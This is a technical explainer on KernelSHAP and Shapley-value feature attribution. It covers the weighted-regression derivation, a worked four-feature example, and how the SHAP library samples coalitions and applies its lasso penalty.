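# KernelSHAP and weighted least squares estimation of Shapley values

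## Shapley values and the cost of computing them

KernelSHAP explains single predictions of machine-learning models by estimating how much each feature of an input contributed to a given output. It runs the model many times on altered copies of the input, in which only some features keep their values, and then fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression coefficients are estimates of Shapley values, which are the shares assigned by a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as part of a wider framework called SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations"). Because KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, it works on both neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.

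### From a prediction to a game

The task is known as feature attribution. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates it with a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions express how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Attribution in this sense is local, so a feature that hardly matters across all applicants can matter a great deal for one of them.

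In a linear model, each feature's contribution is easy to find. If the output is β0 + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd, where d is the number of features, then feature i contributes βi·xi. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this contribution is implicitly measured relative to an input in which feature i equals zero. Zero may be a strange reference value for a feature such as height. A more explicit choice is a baseline, a single reference input such as an applicant with average values. Feature i then contributes βi times the difference between its actual value and its baseline value.

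Most models in use are nonlinear, so the effect of switching one feature from its baseline value to its actual value can depend on which other features have already been switched. For example, a high income may raise a loan score a lot when debts are low but barely at all when they are high. Shapley values account for this by using the model's output for every combination of switched features.

A coalition S is a subset of the d features treated as present. It can also be written as a vector z of zeros and ones, with zi = 1 if feature i is present. A game, or value function, v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition. With one fixed baseline, v(S) is the model's output on a hybrid input that takes the features in S from the input being explained and the rest from the baseline. Each coalition then requires one model evaluation, meaning one run of the model on one input. Practitioners often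 average over many reference inputs instead, which requires more evaluations, but a single baseline is enough for the definitions.

The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, where the players are people or firms. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work that day, and the problem is how to divide the pay. In model explanation, features replace employees and the prediction replaces profit.

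### The Shapley value

When feature i joins a coalition S, the output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This difference is the marginal contribution of feature i to S, and it usually varies from one coalition to the next. The Shapley value φi is a weighted average of all of them:

φi = Σ [ s!·(d − s − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain feature i, and s is the number of features in S. Suppose the features join one at a time, in random order. Of the d! possible orders, s!·(d − s − 1)! begin with the features in S, in any sequence, followed by feature i and then the rest. The fraction is therefore the probability that the features in S, and no others, join before feature i. So the Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders.

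The same fraction equals 1/d times 1/C(d − 1, s), where C(d − 1, s) counts the coalitions of size s among the other features. Each size from 0 to d − 1 therefore has the same total weight, split evenly among the coalitions of that size. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. This coalition must be drawn in two steps, first its size and then its members, each uniformly, because a coin toss for each feature would favour coalitions of medium size.

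Four axioms characterise the Shapley value, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists them under these names:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all features) minus v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
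- Linearity: if one game is a linear combination of two others, its attributions are the same linear combination of theirs.

With a baseline, the total in the efficiency axiom is the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. Shapley's 1953 list had three axioms, which group the requirements slightly differently. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the formula above is the only one that satisfies these axioms. This uniqueness holds for a given game, but Sundararajan and Najmi stress that one model can give rise to many games, depending on how absent features get their values, and each game has its own Shapley values.

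### A game with four features

A small example makes the formula concrete. Take d = 4 and

v = 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 6·z1·z2 + 12·z2·z3·z4

A model that computes 4·x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2 + 12·x2·x3·x4 produces this game when the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0). Feature 1 is worth 4 by itself and feature 2 is worth 2. Together they bring an extra 6. Features 2, 3 and 4 bring an extra 12, but only if all three are present. The game has 16 coalitions:

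| Size | Coalitions and their values |
|---|---|
| 0 | { }: 0 |
| 1 | {1}: 4; {2}: 2; {3}: 0; {4}: 0 |
| 2 | {1,2}: 12; {1,3}: 4; {1,4}: 4; {2,3}: 2; {2,4}: 2; {3,4}: 0 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}: 12; {1,2,4}: 12; {1,3,4}: 4; {2,3,4}: 14 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4}: 24 |

Feature 3 is the easiest to work out because it changes the output only when features 2 and 4 are already present, which happens in two coalitions. Adding it to {2,4} raises the value from 2 to 14, and adding it to {1,2,4} raises the value from 12 to 24. The weights of these coalitions are 2!·1!/4! = 1/12 and 3!·0!/4! = 1/4, so φ3 = 12/12 + 12/4 = 4.

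That 4 is a third of 12, and this is no coincidence. By linearity, one can treat each of the four terms of v as a separate game and add up the results. In the game 12·z2·z3·z4, feature 1 is a dummy and gets nothing. Features 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts sum to 12. Each receives 4. The random orders lead to the same answer: the 12 arrives when the last of the three features joins, and each of them is last in a third of all orders. Every term splits equally among its members in this way:

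- φ1 = 4 + 6/2 = 7
- φ2 = 2 + 6/2 + 12/3 = 9
- φ3 = 12/3 = 4
- φ4 = 12/3 = 4

The four values sum to 24, as efficiency requires. Feature 2 has the largest value, although it is worth only 2 by itself, because it takes part in both interactions. Features 3 and 4 receive 4 each, although neither contributes anything alone. The Shapley values do not reveal the interactions or what each feature is worth alone, because the purely additive game 7·z1 + 9·z2 + 4·z3 + 4·z4 has the same Shapley values.

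The equal split applies to every game, because any game with v(no features) = 0 can be written as a sum of such terms in exactly one way (*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, 2024), and a non-zero starting value only adds a constant. The coefficients of the terms are called Harsanyi dividends. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) uses the equal division of each dividend among the features in its term to explain why the Shapley value is fair, without relying on the axioms.

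### Why exact calculation takes 2^d coalitions

The shortcut worked because the formula for v was known. With a real model, one usually sees only outputs, and recovering the dividends takes many of them. For example, the dividend of {2,3,4} requires the values of eight coalitions. It is the value of the trio, minus the values of its three pairs, plus the values of its three single features, minus the value of the empty coalition: 14 − (2 + 2 + 0) + (2 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 12. The dividend of all four features, which is zero here, requires the values of all sixteen coalitions.

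The original formula takes no less computation. If a coalition S contains feature i, v(S) appears in the sum for i as the value after i joins; otherwise, it appears as the value before i joins. Its weight is nonzero in both cases. A single unknown coalition value therefore leaves all d Shapley values undetermined, unless something else is known about the game.

A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, so each additional feature doubles the number. Four features give 16, ten give 1,024, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about 1.07 billion. If one evaluation takes a millisecond, explaining one prediction of a thirty-feature model takes more than twelve days. The health survey NHANES, one of the datasets on which Chen and colleagues compare estimators, has 79 features and therefore about 6 × 10^23 coalitions.

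*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 result by Deng and Papadimitriou that exact computation is NP-hard. No known method for the general case avoids explosive growth in running time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exact values can be computed quickly for some models with a known structure. For a linear model and a single baseline, φi is βi times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. For decision trees, Interventional TreeSHAP finds the exact values in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. KernelSHAP is meant for models whose structure offers no such shortcut.

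### Estimating from a sample of coalitions

When running all 2^d evaluations is impractical, one has to estimate the Shapley values. One family of estimators samples marginal contributions. For feature 3 in the example, one draws a coalition of the other features at random, first its size and then its members, and records how much feature 3 adds to it. The result is 12 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. The estimate of φ3 is the average over many draws.

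Statisticians judge estimators by their bias and variance. The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average result, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and the true value. A single draw for feature 3 averages 12 × 1/3 = 4, which is the true value, so this estimator is unbiased. But each draw is either 0 or 12, so any single draw is far from 4. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the results from their own average. It is 32 for a single draw and 32/n for the average of n independent draws.

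A simpler rule evaluates only the full and the empty coalition and divides the 24 equally, giving 6 to each feature. Its variance is zero because it gives the same answer every time, but it has a bias of 2 for feature 3. The expected squared error of any estimator is its variance plus the square of its bias, so the rule's squared error for feature 3 is 4. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) applies this decomposition to two versions of the method. The unbiased estimator needs eight draws to match the simpler rule and does worse on average with fewer, so an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one when evaluations are scarce.

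The lazy rule never improves, however. An estimator is consistent if its results converge to the true values as the sample grows. Averaging marginal contributions is consistent, and dividing equally is not. An estimator can also be biased at every sample size and still be consistent, provided the bias shrinks to zero. (Lundberg and Lee also use "consistency" for something unrelated, the requirement that a feature's attribution should not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.)

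Sampling marginal contributions separately is wasteful because each sample takes two evaluations and helps estimate the Shapley value of only one feature. In 2009, Castro and colleagues published a method that instead adds all the features one at a time in a random order, so that consecutive features share an evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, this halves the number of evaluations. Even then, evaluating a coalition partway through the order helps estimate the Shapley values of only the feature just added and the one added next.

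The other family, to which KernelSHAP belongs, estimates all d values jointly by regression. It takes an additive function u(z) = β0 + β1·z1 + … + βd·zd and finds the coefficients that bring u as close as possible to v on the coalitions evaluated. Each coalition therefore affects the estimates for all features. In the example, v({2,3}) = 2 implies that β0 + β2 + β3 should be near 2. Because the efficiency constraint fixes the sum of β1 to β4 at 24, this value also affects the estimates of β1 and β4. Lundberg and Lee found that joint estimation needs fewer model evaluations than separate sampling for similar accuracy. Methods without regression can also use each evaluation for every feature. Kolpaczki and colleagues keep two running averages for each feature, one of coalition values with the feature and one without, and in the refined version of their algorithm each sampled coalition updates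 the estimates of all features.

"As close as possible" is usually defined by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between u and v over all the coalitions. In the simplest case, with only one number b to choose, the b with the smallest sum of squared distances to 4, 4 and 10 is their mean, 6. A weight multiplies an observation's squared gap before the gaps are summed, so increasing an observation's weight moves the fit closer to it. If the 10 has a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the best b moves from 6 to 7.

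The Shapley value of a feature is the difference between two weighted means of coalition values, one over coalitions with the feature and one over the same coalitions without it. Least squares also produces weighted means, and Lundberg and Lee base their intuition for KernelSHAP on this link. It suggests looking for weights that make a regression on coalition values return the Shapley values. The weights that do this are called the Shapley kernel.

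## Shapley values as the solution of a weighted regression

The Shapley kernel gives every coalition of size s the weight

μ(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s)·s·(d − s) ]

With four features, the weight is 1/4 for single features, 1/8 for pairs and 1/4 for trios. The theorem behind KernelSHAP concerns the additive functions u(z) = β0 + β1·z1 + … + βd·zd that agree with v on the empty coalition and on the full one. Exactly one of these functions minimizes the weighted sum of squared gaps

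Σ μ(s)·[ u(S) − v(S) ]²

over all the other coalitions, and its coefficients β1 to βd are the Shapley values of v.

### From infinite weights to constraints

At s = 0 and s = d the denominator of the kernel is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any difference between u and v at these two coalitions would make the sum infinite, so the best u equals v at both. On the empty coalition u equals β0, so β0 must equal v(no features). On the full coalition u equals β0 plus all the other coefficients, so β1 to βd must sum to v(all features) minus v(no features), which is the efficiency constraint. Covert and Lee write the problem as a regression on the remaining 2^d − 2 coalitions subject to these two equations. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the equations to eliminate two unknowns before solving.

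A large finite weight would have nearly the same effect. Suppose that in the four-feature game of the previous section, whose Shapley values are 7, 9, 4 and 4, the empty and full coalitions both had weight c and no constraint applied. Every coefficient would fall short of its Shapley value by 3/(8c + 2), which is 0.3 for c = 1 and about 0.004 for c = 100. The shortfall is the same for all features because one of these coalitions contains every feature and the other contains none, so their weight affects all the coefficients equally.

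### Solving the regression

Subtracting v(no features) from every coalition value doesn't change any marginal contribution, so we can assume that v(no features) = 0, which makes β0 zero. We write T for v(all features), the total to be divided among the features.

When one expands the squares, the product βi·βj appears with a multiplier equal to the total kernel weight of the coalitions that contain both i and j. These multipliers form a d × d table called the weighted cross-product matrix. Because the kernel depends only on size, all the diagonal entries are equal and so are all the off-diagonal ones. The difference between the two is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. There are C(d − 2, s − 1) of these at size s, and

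C(d − 2, s − 1)·μ(s) = 1/d

at every size, because C(d − 2, s − 1) divided by C(d, s) is s·(d − s)/[d·(d − 1)], which cancels everything in the kernel that depends on s. There are d − 1 sizes, so the difference is (d − 1)/d. The matrix is therefore (d − 1)/d times the identity matrix, plus a matrix whose entries are all the same. With four features, the diagonal entries are 11/8 and the others are 5/8, and the difference is 3/4.

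The constant part would drop out if the coefficients summed to zero, but they sum to T. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) therefore centre the coefficients, writing each as an equal share plus a deviation, βi = T/d + xi, where the deviations sum to zero. The efficiency constraint then holds automatically, and only the deviations need to be found.

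In terms of the deviations, the quadratic part of the sum of squares is only (d − 1)/d · Σ xi². The rest, apart from a constant, is −2·Σ gi·xi, where

gi = Σ μ(s)·(zi − s/d)·v(S)

This expression for gi depends on two cancellations:

- Subtracting s/d from zi changes nothing, because it multiplies the sum of the deviations, which is zero.
- The equal shares contribute s·T/d to u(S), but this has no effect on gi. Among the coalitions of size s, a fraction s/d contain feature i, so the terms zi − s/d sum to zero over them, and anything that depends only on size cancels.

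What remains is one separate parabola for each feature, (d − 1)/d · xi² − 2·gi·xi, with its lowest point at xi = d/(d − 1) · gi. These values satisfy the requirement that the deviations sum to zero, because within each coalition the terms zi − s/d add up to s − s = 0. Restoring v(no features) gives the closed form

βi = [ v(all) − v(none) ]/d + d/(d − 1) · Σ μ(s)·(zi − s/d)·[ v(S) − v(none) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. Each feature starts from an equal share of the total. It then gains from high-valued coalitions that include it and loses from high-valued coalitions that leave it out.

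The second cancellation also means that subtracting any multiple of s from the coalition values doesn't change the result. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues use this to describe several estimators with a single formula. When only a sample of coalitions is used, the cancellation is no longer exact, so the choice of multiple can affect the estimate.

### Why the solution is the Shapley value

Both the closed form and the Shapley formula are weighted sums of coalition values. To prove that they agree for every game, it is enough to check that they give each coalition value the same multiplier.

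If S contains feature i, zi − s/d equals (d − s)/d, and the multiplier of v(S) in the closed form is

μ(s)·(d − s)/(d − 1) = 1/[ s·C(d, s) ] = (s − 1)!·(d − s)!/d!

In the Shapley formula, this is the weight of the marginal contribution that feature i makes when it joins the other s − 1 members of S. If S does not contain feature i, the multiplier is

−μ(s)·s/(d − 1) = −s!·(d − s − 1)!/d!

which is minus the weight of the marginal contribution that feature i makes when it joins S. The full coalition has the multiplier 1/d in both formulas and the empty coalition has −1/d. All 2^d multipliers agree, which completes the proof.

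The four-feature game provides a check. The total is 24, so the equal share is 6. For feature 1, the sum in the closed form has these parts:

| Size | Kernel weight | Sum of (z1 − s/4)·v(S) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 · 4 − 1/4 · 2 = 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 · 20 − 1/2 · 4 = 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 · 28 − 3/4 · 14 = −3.5 | −0.875 |

The products add up to 0.75, and multiplying by d/(d − 1) = 4/3 gives 1. The coefficient of feature 1 is therefore 6 + 1 = 7, which is its Shapley value. The same calculation gives deviations of 3 for feature 2 and −2 for each of features 3 and 4, so their Shapley values are 9, 4 and 4.

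### The shape of the kernel

The kernel is symmetric, so a coalition and its complement have the same weight. Medium-sized coalitions have the lowest weights. In the 15-feature case that Lundberg and Lee plot, a coalition of one feature has weight 1/15 and a coalition of seven has weight 1/25,740, which is 1,716 times smaller.

The identity C(d − 2, s − 1)·μ(s) = 1/d explains the kernel's shape. The regression compares features i and j using coalitions that contain one but not the other. At each size s, C(d − 2, s − 1) coalitions contain i but not j, and the same number contain j but not i. The kernel gives each of these two groups a total weight of 1/d, whatever the size. The groups are small at the extreme sizes and large in the middle, so each medium-sized coalition receives little weight. Medium sizes still matter as a group: with 15 features, the 6,435 coalitions of seven together weigh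 a quarter as much as the 15 single features.

It is easy to confuse the kernel with two other quantities that also depend on coalition size. One is the multiplier of v(S) in the Shapley formula. The other is the probability that KernelSHAP draws S when it works from a sample, as it must when d is large. With four features, the three compare as follows:

| Size of S | Regression weight | Multiplier of v(S) in φi if S contains i | Multiplier if it does not | Probability of drawing S |
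|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | – | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/11 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | −1/12 | 1/22 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | −1/4 | 1/11 |
| 4 | infinite | 1/4 | – | 0 |

Each coalition has a single nonnegative regression weight, which is the same for every feature. In the Shapley formula, however, the multiplier on a coalition's value is positive for features in the coalition and negative for features outside it. With four features, for example, the value of {1} is multiplied by 1/4 in φ1 and by −1/12 in each of φ2, φ3 and φ4.

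The probabilities in the last column are the kernel weights divided by their total, 11/4. The empty and full coalitions have probability zero because the estimator always evaluates them. Covert and Lee show that coalitions drawn with these probabilities enter the sampled regression with equal weights. The kernel already determines how often each coalition is drawn, so weighting by it again would count it twice. An estimator can also draw coalitions with other probabilities, provided that it weights each one by μ(s) divided by its probability. The kernel determines the values being estimated, and the sampling probabilities affect only how accurately a given sample estimates them.

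### Least squares in game theory

Game theorists knew the result long before anyone used it to explain models. According to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, M. Keane posed and solved a closely related problem in 1968. (TU stands for "transferable utility", which means that a coalition can divide its value freely among its members.) The excess of a coalition is its value minus the total its members receive under a proposed division. Among all divisions that distribute exactly v(all features), Keane looked for the one that minimizes the weighted sum of squared differences between the excesses and their average.

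This problem has the same solution as fitting an additive function when the weights depend only on coalition size. A coalition's members receive u(S), so the excess is the gap between v(S) and u(S). Every division of the same total gives the same average excess, because the coalitions of each size contain every feature equally often. Minimizing the squared deviations from this fixed average is therefore equivalent to minimizing the squared gaps.

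The usual reference for the Shapley value as a least-squares solution is *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form* (Charnes, Golany and colleagues, 1988), which Chen, Seshadri and colleagues credit with the key observation behind KernelSHAP. *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) considered different weights that depend on coalition size, named the resulting solutions least square values, and characterized them by axioms. The Shapley value is the member of this family whose weights are given by the Shapley kernel.

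The Shapley value is not the only value for cooperative games that solves a least-squares problem. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) proves that every value that depends linearly on the game solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints, if the weights can be negative. The regression is therefore a way to compute Shapley values, and the case for using them still rests on their axioms.

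### LIME and the route to KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee arrived at the kernel from machine learning, starting with LIME, an explanation method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME also switches parts of an input on and off, runs the model on the altered inputs and fits a linear function to the outputs. For text, switching off a word sets its count to zero. For images, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and switching one off replaces it with an average of its neighbours.

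LIME and KernelSHAP differ in the regression. LIME is meant to give a good approximation near the input being explained, so its kernel gives more weight to coalitions close to the full one. It can also add a penalty for complicated explanations. Its designers chose the kernel and the penalty by judgement rather than deriving them from requirements on the attributions. Lundberg and Lee worked out which choices make the same kind of regression return Shapley values: a squared loss, no penalty and the Shapley kernel.

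A kernel that simply gives more weight to nearby coalitions does not recover the Shapley values in the four-feature game. One made-up kernel of this kind gives the full coalition a weight of 1 and halves the weight with every feature removed. Fitting the additive function with this kernel, without constraints or a penalty, gives coefficients of 8, 11.3, 5.3 and 5.3, compared with Shapley values of 7, 9, 4 and 4. All four are too high because large coalitions dominate the fit, and features in this game contribute most when many others are present. The coefficients sum to 30, although the output rises by only 24 from the baseline to the input. The fitted values for the empty and full coalitions, about −9.8 and 20.2, are also wrong.

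More samples would not remove this discrepancy, because the regression would converge to the wrong values. Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's public implementation with KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. They found that LIME's attributions can differ significantly from the Shapley values. Whether this counts against LIME depends on whether the goal is to approximate the model closely near the input or to divide its output fairly among the features.

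In a footnote, Lundberg and Lee report that they discovered the parallel with the 1988 econometric result while preparing their manuscript. One conference reviewer called their own proof "incomplete and hastily written". The supplement relied partly on a computer check for functions of up to 10 inputs, and the reviewer objected that the code compared final attributions for one model instead of the multipliers of the coalition values. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues.

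Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, identifies a smaller remaining gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. The proof gives the empty and full coalitions a finite weight c, lets c grow without limit, and assumes without proof that the solutions converge to the solution of the limiting problem. The assumption is correct in this case because, as in the four-feature example, a finite c shifts all coefficients by the same amount, and the shift shrinks to zero as c grows. Van Batenburg avoids the question by imposing the two constraints from the start. He uses them to eliminate the intercept and the last coefficient, solves for the other d − 1, and checks the multipliers case by case.

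The thesis also corrects the argument that led Lundberg and Lee to look for the kernel. They claimed that the Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy efficiency, assign zero to missing features, and meet the consistency requirement on changes to the model. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and shows that uniqueness also requires symmetry. The regression theorem is unaffected because its proof uses only the Shapley formula.

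### How well the additive function fits

The theorem identifies the best additive function under the two constraints, but that function can still approximate v poorly. In the four-feature game, the fitted function 7·z1 + 9·z2 + 4·z3 + 4·z4 is exact for the empty and full coalitions but too high by 3 to 11 for the other 14. For {2,3}, it gives 13, while the true value is 2. The weighted sum of squared gaps is 139.5, only about 9 percent lower than the 153 that results from giving every feature an equal 6.

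The gaps come from interactions, which no additive function can represent and which cannot be read off the Shapley values. An attribution can therefore be a poor forecast of how the output changes when a feature is removed. Feature 3 has a Shapley value of 4, but removing it from the full coalition lowers the output by 12.

The forecast change can even have the wrong sign. In one of Lundberg and Lee's user studies, a sickness score is 2 when a patient has both fever and cough, 5 when the patient has only one of them, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. The additive function therefore assigns a score of 1 to fever alone, but the actual score is 5. Removing the cough raises the score by 3, whereas the additive function predicts a fall of 1. Participants' explanations agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with the other methods' results,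 but participants were asked to divide credit for the score of 2, not to predict the score for a patient with one symptom.

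## How KernelSHAP samples coalitions and solves the regression

The regression in the previous section runs over all 2^d coalitions, so solving it exactly takes as many model evaluations as the Shapley formula. KernelSHAP saves evaluations by fitting the additive function to a sample of coalitions. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition. The difference between them, T = v(all) − v(none), is the total that the attributions must add up to.
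2. Draw L of the remaining coalitions at random, choosing coalition S each time with a probability p(S) that is proportional to its kernel weight μ(s).
3. Evaluate v on the coalitions drawn. The same coalition can come up more than once, so the number of different coalitions, m, may be smaller than L.
4. Among the additive functions with β0 = v(none) and β1 + … + βd = T, find the one with the smallest average squared gap from v over the L draws.

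The estimator can sample coalitions without listing them all. It first draws a coalition size s, with probability proportional to C(d, s)·μ(s) = (d − 1)/[s·(d − s)], and then picks s features uniformly at random. With four features (d = 4), sizes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

The fourth step weights every draw equally because the second step already samples coalitions in proportion to the kernel. Over many draws, the average squared gap approaches Σ p(S)·[u(S) − v(S)]². This is the kernel-weighted sum from the theorem divided by a constant, so the same u minimizes both. Multiplying each draw by μ(s) as well would weight coalitions by the square of the kernel. In the four-feature game, the estimates would then converge to 6.4, 9.2, 4.2 and 4.2 instead of the Shapley values 7, 9, 4 and 4.

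### The solution formula

Covert and Lee write the solution of the fourth step in terms of a matrix Â and a vector b̂, both of which are averages over the draws:

- Entry (i, j) of Â is the fraction of draws that contain both feature i and feature j. On the diagonal, it is the fraction that contain feature i.
- Entry i of b̂ is the average of v(S) − v(none), with a zero in place of every draw that lacks feature i.

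The estimated coefficients are

β̂ = Â⁻¹·(b̂ − λ·1), where λ = (1ᵀ·Â⁻¹·b̂ − T) / (1ᵀ·Â⁻¹·1)

Here 1 is a vector of d ones, and multiplying a vector by 1ᵀ adds up its entries. Without the efficiency constraint, the best coefficients would be Â⁻¹·b̂. These rarely sum to T, so the formula subtracts λ·Â⁻¹·1, where λ is chosen to make the coefficients sum to T.

Suppose the sample in the four-feature game contains each single feature and each trio once. Every feature is in half of these eight coalitions and every pair of features is in a quarter, so Â has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. For feature 1, the relevant values are 4, 12, 12 and 4, which sum to 32, and dividing by 8 gives 4. The full vector b̂ is (4, 5, 3.75, 3.75). The unconstrained coefficients are 2.8, 6.8, 1.8 and 1.8. They sum to 13.2, which is 10.8 short of 24, so the correction adds 2.7 to each. The estimates are 5.5, 9.5,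 4.5 and 4.5.

Adding the six pairs, each with half the weight of a single feature or a trio, completes the regression. The off-diagonal entries of Â fall to 5/22 and b̂ becomes (42/11, 48/11, 3, 3). The unconstrained coefficients are 4, 6, 1 and 1. They sum to 12, but the total must be 24, so adding 3 to each gives exactly 7, 9, 4 and 4.

The correction is the same for every feature here because both sets of coalitions treat the features symmetrically. In a random sample, some features appear more often than others, so the corrections differ. Â is invertible only if the sample contains at least d different coalitions. Once the coalition values are available, solving the equations takes on the order of d³ operations, which is usually little computation compared with running the model. Because Â does not depend on the model, someone explaining many predictions can use one sample of coalitions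 for all of them and invert Â once.

### How the SHAP library chooses coalitions

The Python library SHAP chooses some coalitions by a fixed rule and draws others at random. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2025) describes the procedure in version 0.46.0. The library starts with the coalitions of one feature and of d − 1 features, and includes all of them if the budget is large enough that random sampling would draw each one at least once on average. It then applies the same test to sizes 2 and d − 2 with the remaining budget, and continues toward the middle sizes until a pair fails the test.

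With ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions, each coalition of size 1 or 9 has a probability of 0.0196, so it would be drawn about twice in 100 draws. The library therefore includes all 20 of these coalitions, which leaves a budget of 80. Each of the 90 coalitions of sizes 2 and 8 has a probability of about 0.004 in the remaining draws. The library would include all 90 only if the remaining budget were at least 248, which means a total budget of at least 268. It therefore fills the other 80 places with random coalitions of sizes 2 to 8.

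Enumeration leaves less of the sample to chance. In 100 purely random draws, a given single-feature coalition has about a 14 percent chance of being missed, even though these coalitions have the largest weights.

The enumerated coalitions keep their exact kernel weights. Each sampled coalition gets a weight proportional to how often it was drawn, scaled so that these weights sum to the kernel weight of all the coalitions the library did not enumerate. In the ten-feature example, this is 61 percent of the total. This weight matters because the middle sizes contain information that the outer sizes lack. In the four-feature game, leaving out the pairs changed feature 1's attribution from 7 to 5.5.

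A few sampled coalitions must then represent many others, so the estimates depend on which ones are drawn. Suppose the sample for the four-feature game contains all the single features and trios but only two of the six pairs, and those two share the total weight of all six. If the two pairs are {1,2} and {3,4}, the estimates for features 1 to 4 are 6.4, 10.4, 3.6 and 3.6. If they are {1,3} and {2,4}, the estimates are 6.4, 8.6, 5.4 and 3.6. Features 3 and 4 have the same Shapley value, but their estimates differ by 1.8 in the second sample.

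When the library samples a coalition, it also adds the complement, which makes the estimates less variable. Olsen and Jullum found that when d is even, the library does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half of the features, but they could not tell whether this was deliberate. The library also stops sampling once the number of draws reaches four times the remaining budget, so if many draws are repeats, it can end up with fewer coalitions than the user requested.

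The SHAP documentation gives the default budget as 2d + 2,048 for a model with d features. The budget is the number of coalitions, although the documentation describes it as the number of times the library re-evaluates the model. Each coalition requires one model evaluation per background row, so with 20 features and 100 background rows, the default budget of 2,088 coalitions takes 208,800 evaluations. The default covers every coalition for models with up to 11 features, which have at most 2,046 coalitions apart from the empty and full ones. With 12 features, it covers about half.

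### The L1 penalty

The library can also add an L1 (lasso) penalty, a multiple of |β1| + … + |βd|, to the sum that the regression minimizes. The penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero and sets the weakest ones exactly to zero. According to the documentation, the library uses a debiased lasso, in which the penalty only selects which features to keep and a second regression without a penalty estimates their coefficients. This avoids shrinking the attributions of the remaining features.

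Since version 0.47.0, the default setting has been "num_features(10)", which keeps ten features. The earlier default, "auto", applied a penalty only if the sample covered less than 20 percent of the possible coalitions. It then chose the number of features by the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and few coefficients. With the default budget, "auto" applied no penalty to models with up to 13 features. The current default assigns zero to at least three features of a 13-feature model, and to one feature of an 11-feature model even though the budget covers every coalition. The same call can therefore return different attributions before and after the change.

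The results must still sum to T, so the dropped attributions go to the remaining features, in equal shares if the regression uses all coalitions. For example, if a limit of two keeps features 1 and 2 in the four-feature game, the estimates become 11, 13, 0 and 0. Features 3 and 4 each lose their attribution of 4, which raises the estimates for features 1 and 2 by 4 each. Larger samples would not correct this.

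The penalty helps when most features have no influence on the model's output, because setting their estimates to zero removes noise. This matters most when the sample has few coalitions per feature. If many features have small but real effects, the penalty drops them and inflates the estimates for the rest. A zero in the output can mean either that a feature has no effect or that it was not among the top ten. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, which covers a method built on the SHAP library, lists 0 and False as the settings that disable the penalty.

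### The 2017 comparison

Lundberg and Lee used a debiased lasso in their original test of KernelSHAP. They ran the test on the two decision trees mentioned earlier, one dense and one sparse, and compared KernelSHAP with LIME and Shapley sampling values, a method that samples marginal contributions separately for each feature. For each tree, they explained a single input and tracked one feature's estimate as the number of model evaluations grew. They repeated every estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles.

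Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP's advantage over separate sampling was particularly clear with a lasso penalty. The penalty suits the sparse tree unusually well because 97 of the tree's 100 Shapley values are zero, so the comparison combines the benefit of joint regression with that of the penalty. The experiment also tested only two trees, with one input and one feature each, which is little evidence about other models. It was a reasonable demonstration in 2017, but later studies use far more inputs and include stronger competing estimators.

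### Repeated draws and corrected weights

If the program stores each coalition's value, drawing the same coalition twice requires no extra model evaluation, but the coalition then counts twice in the regression. Coalitions of the same size all have the same kernel weight, yet by chance one may count three times and another only once. Olsen and Jullum identify this as an avoidable source of error.

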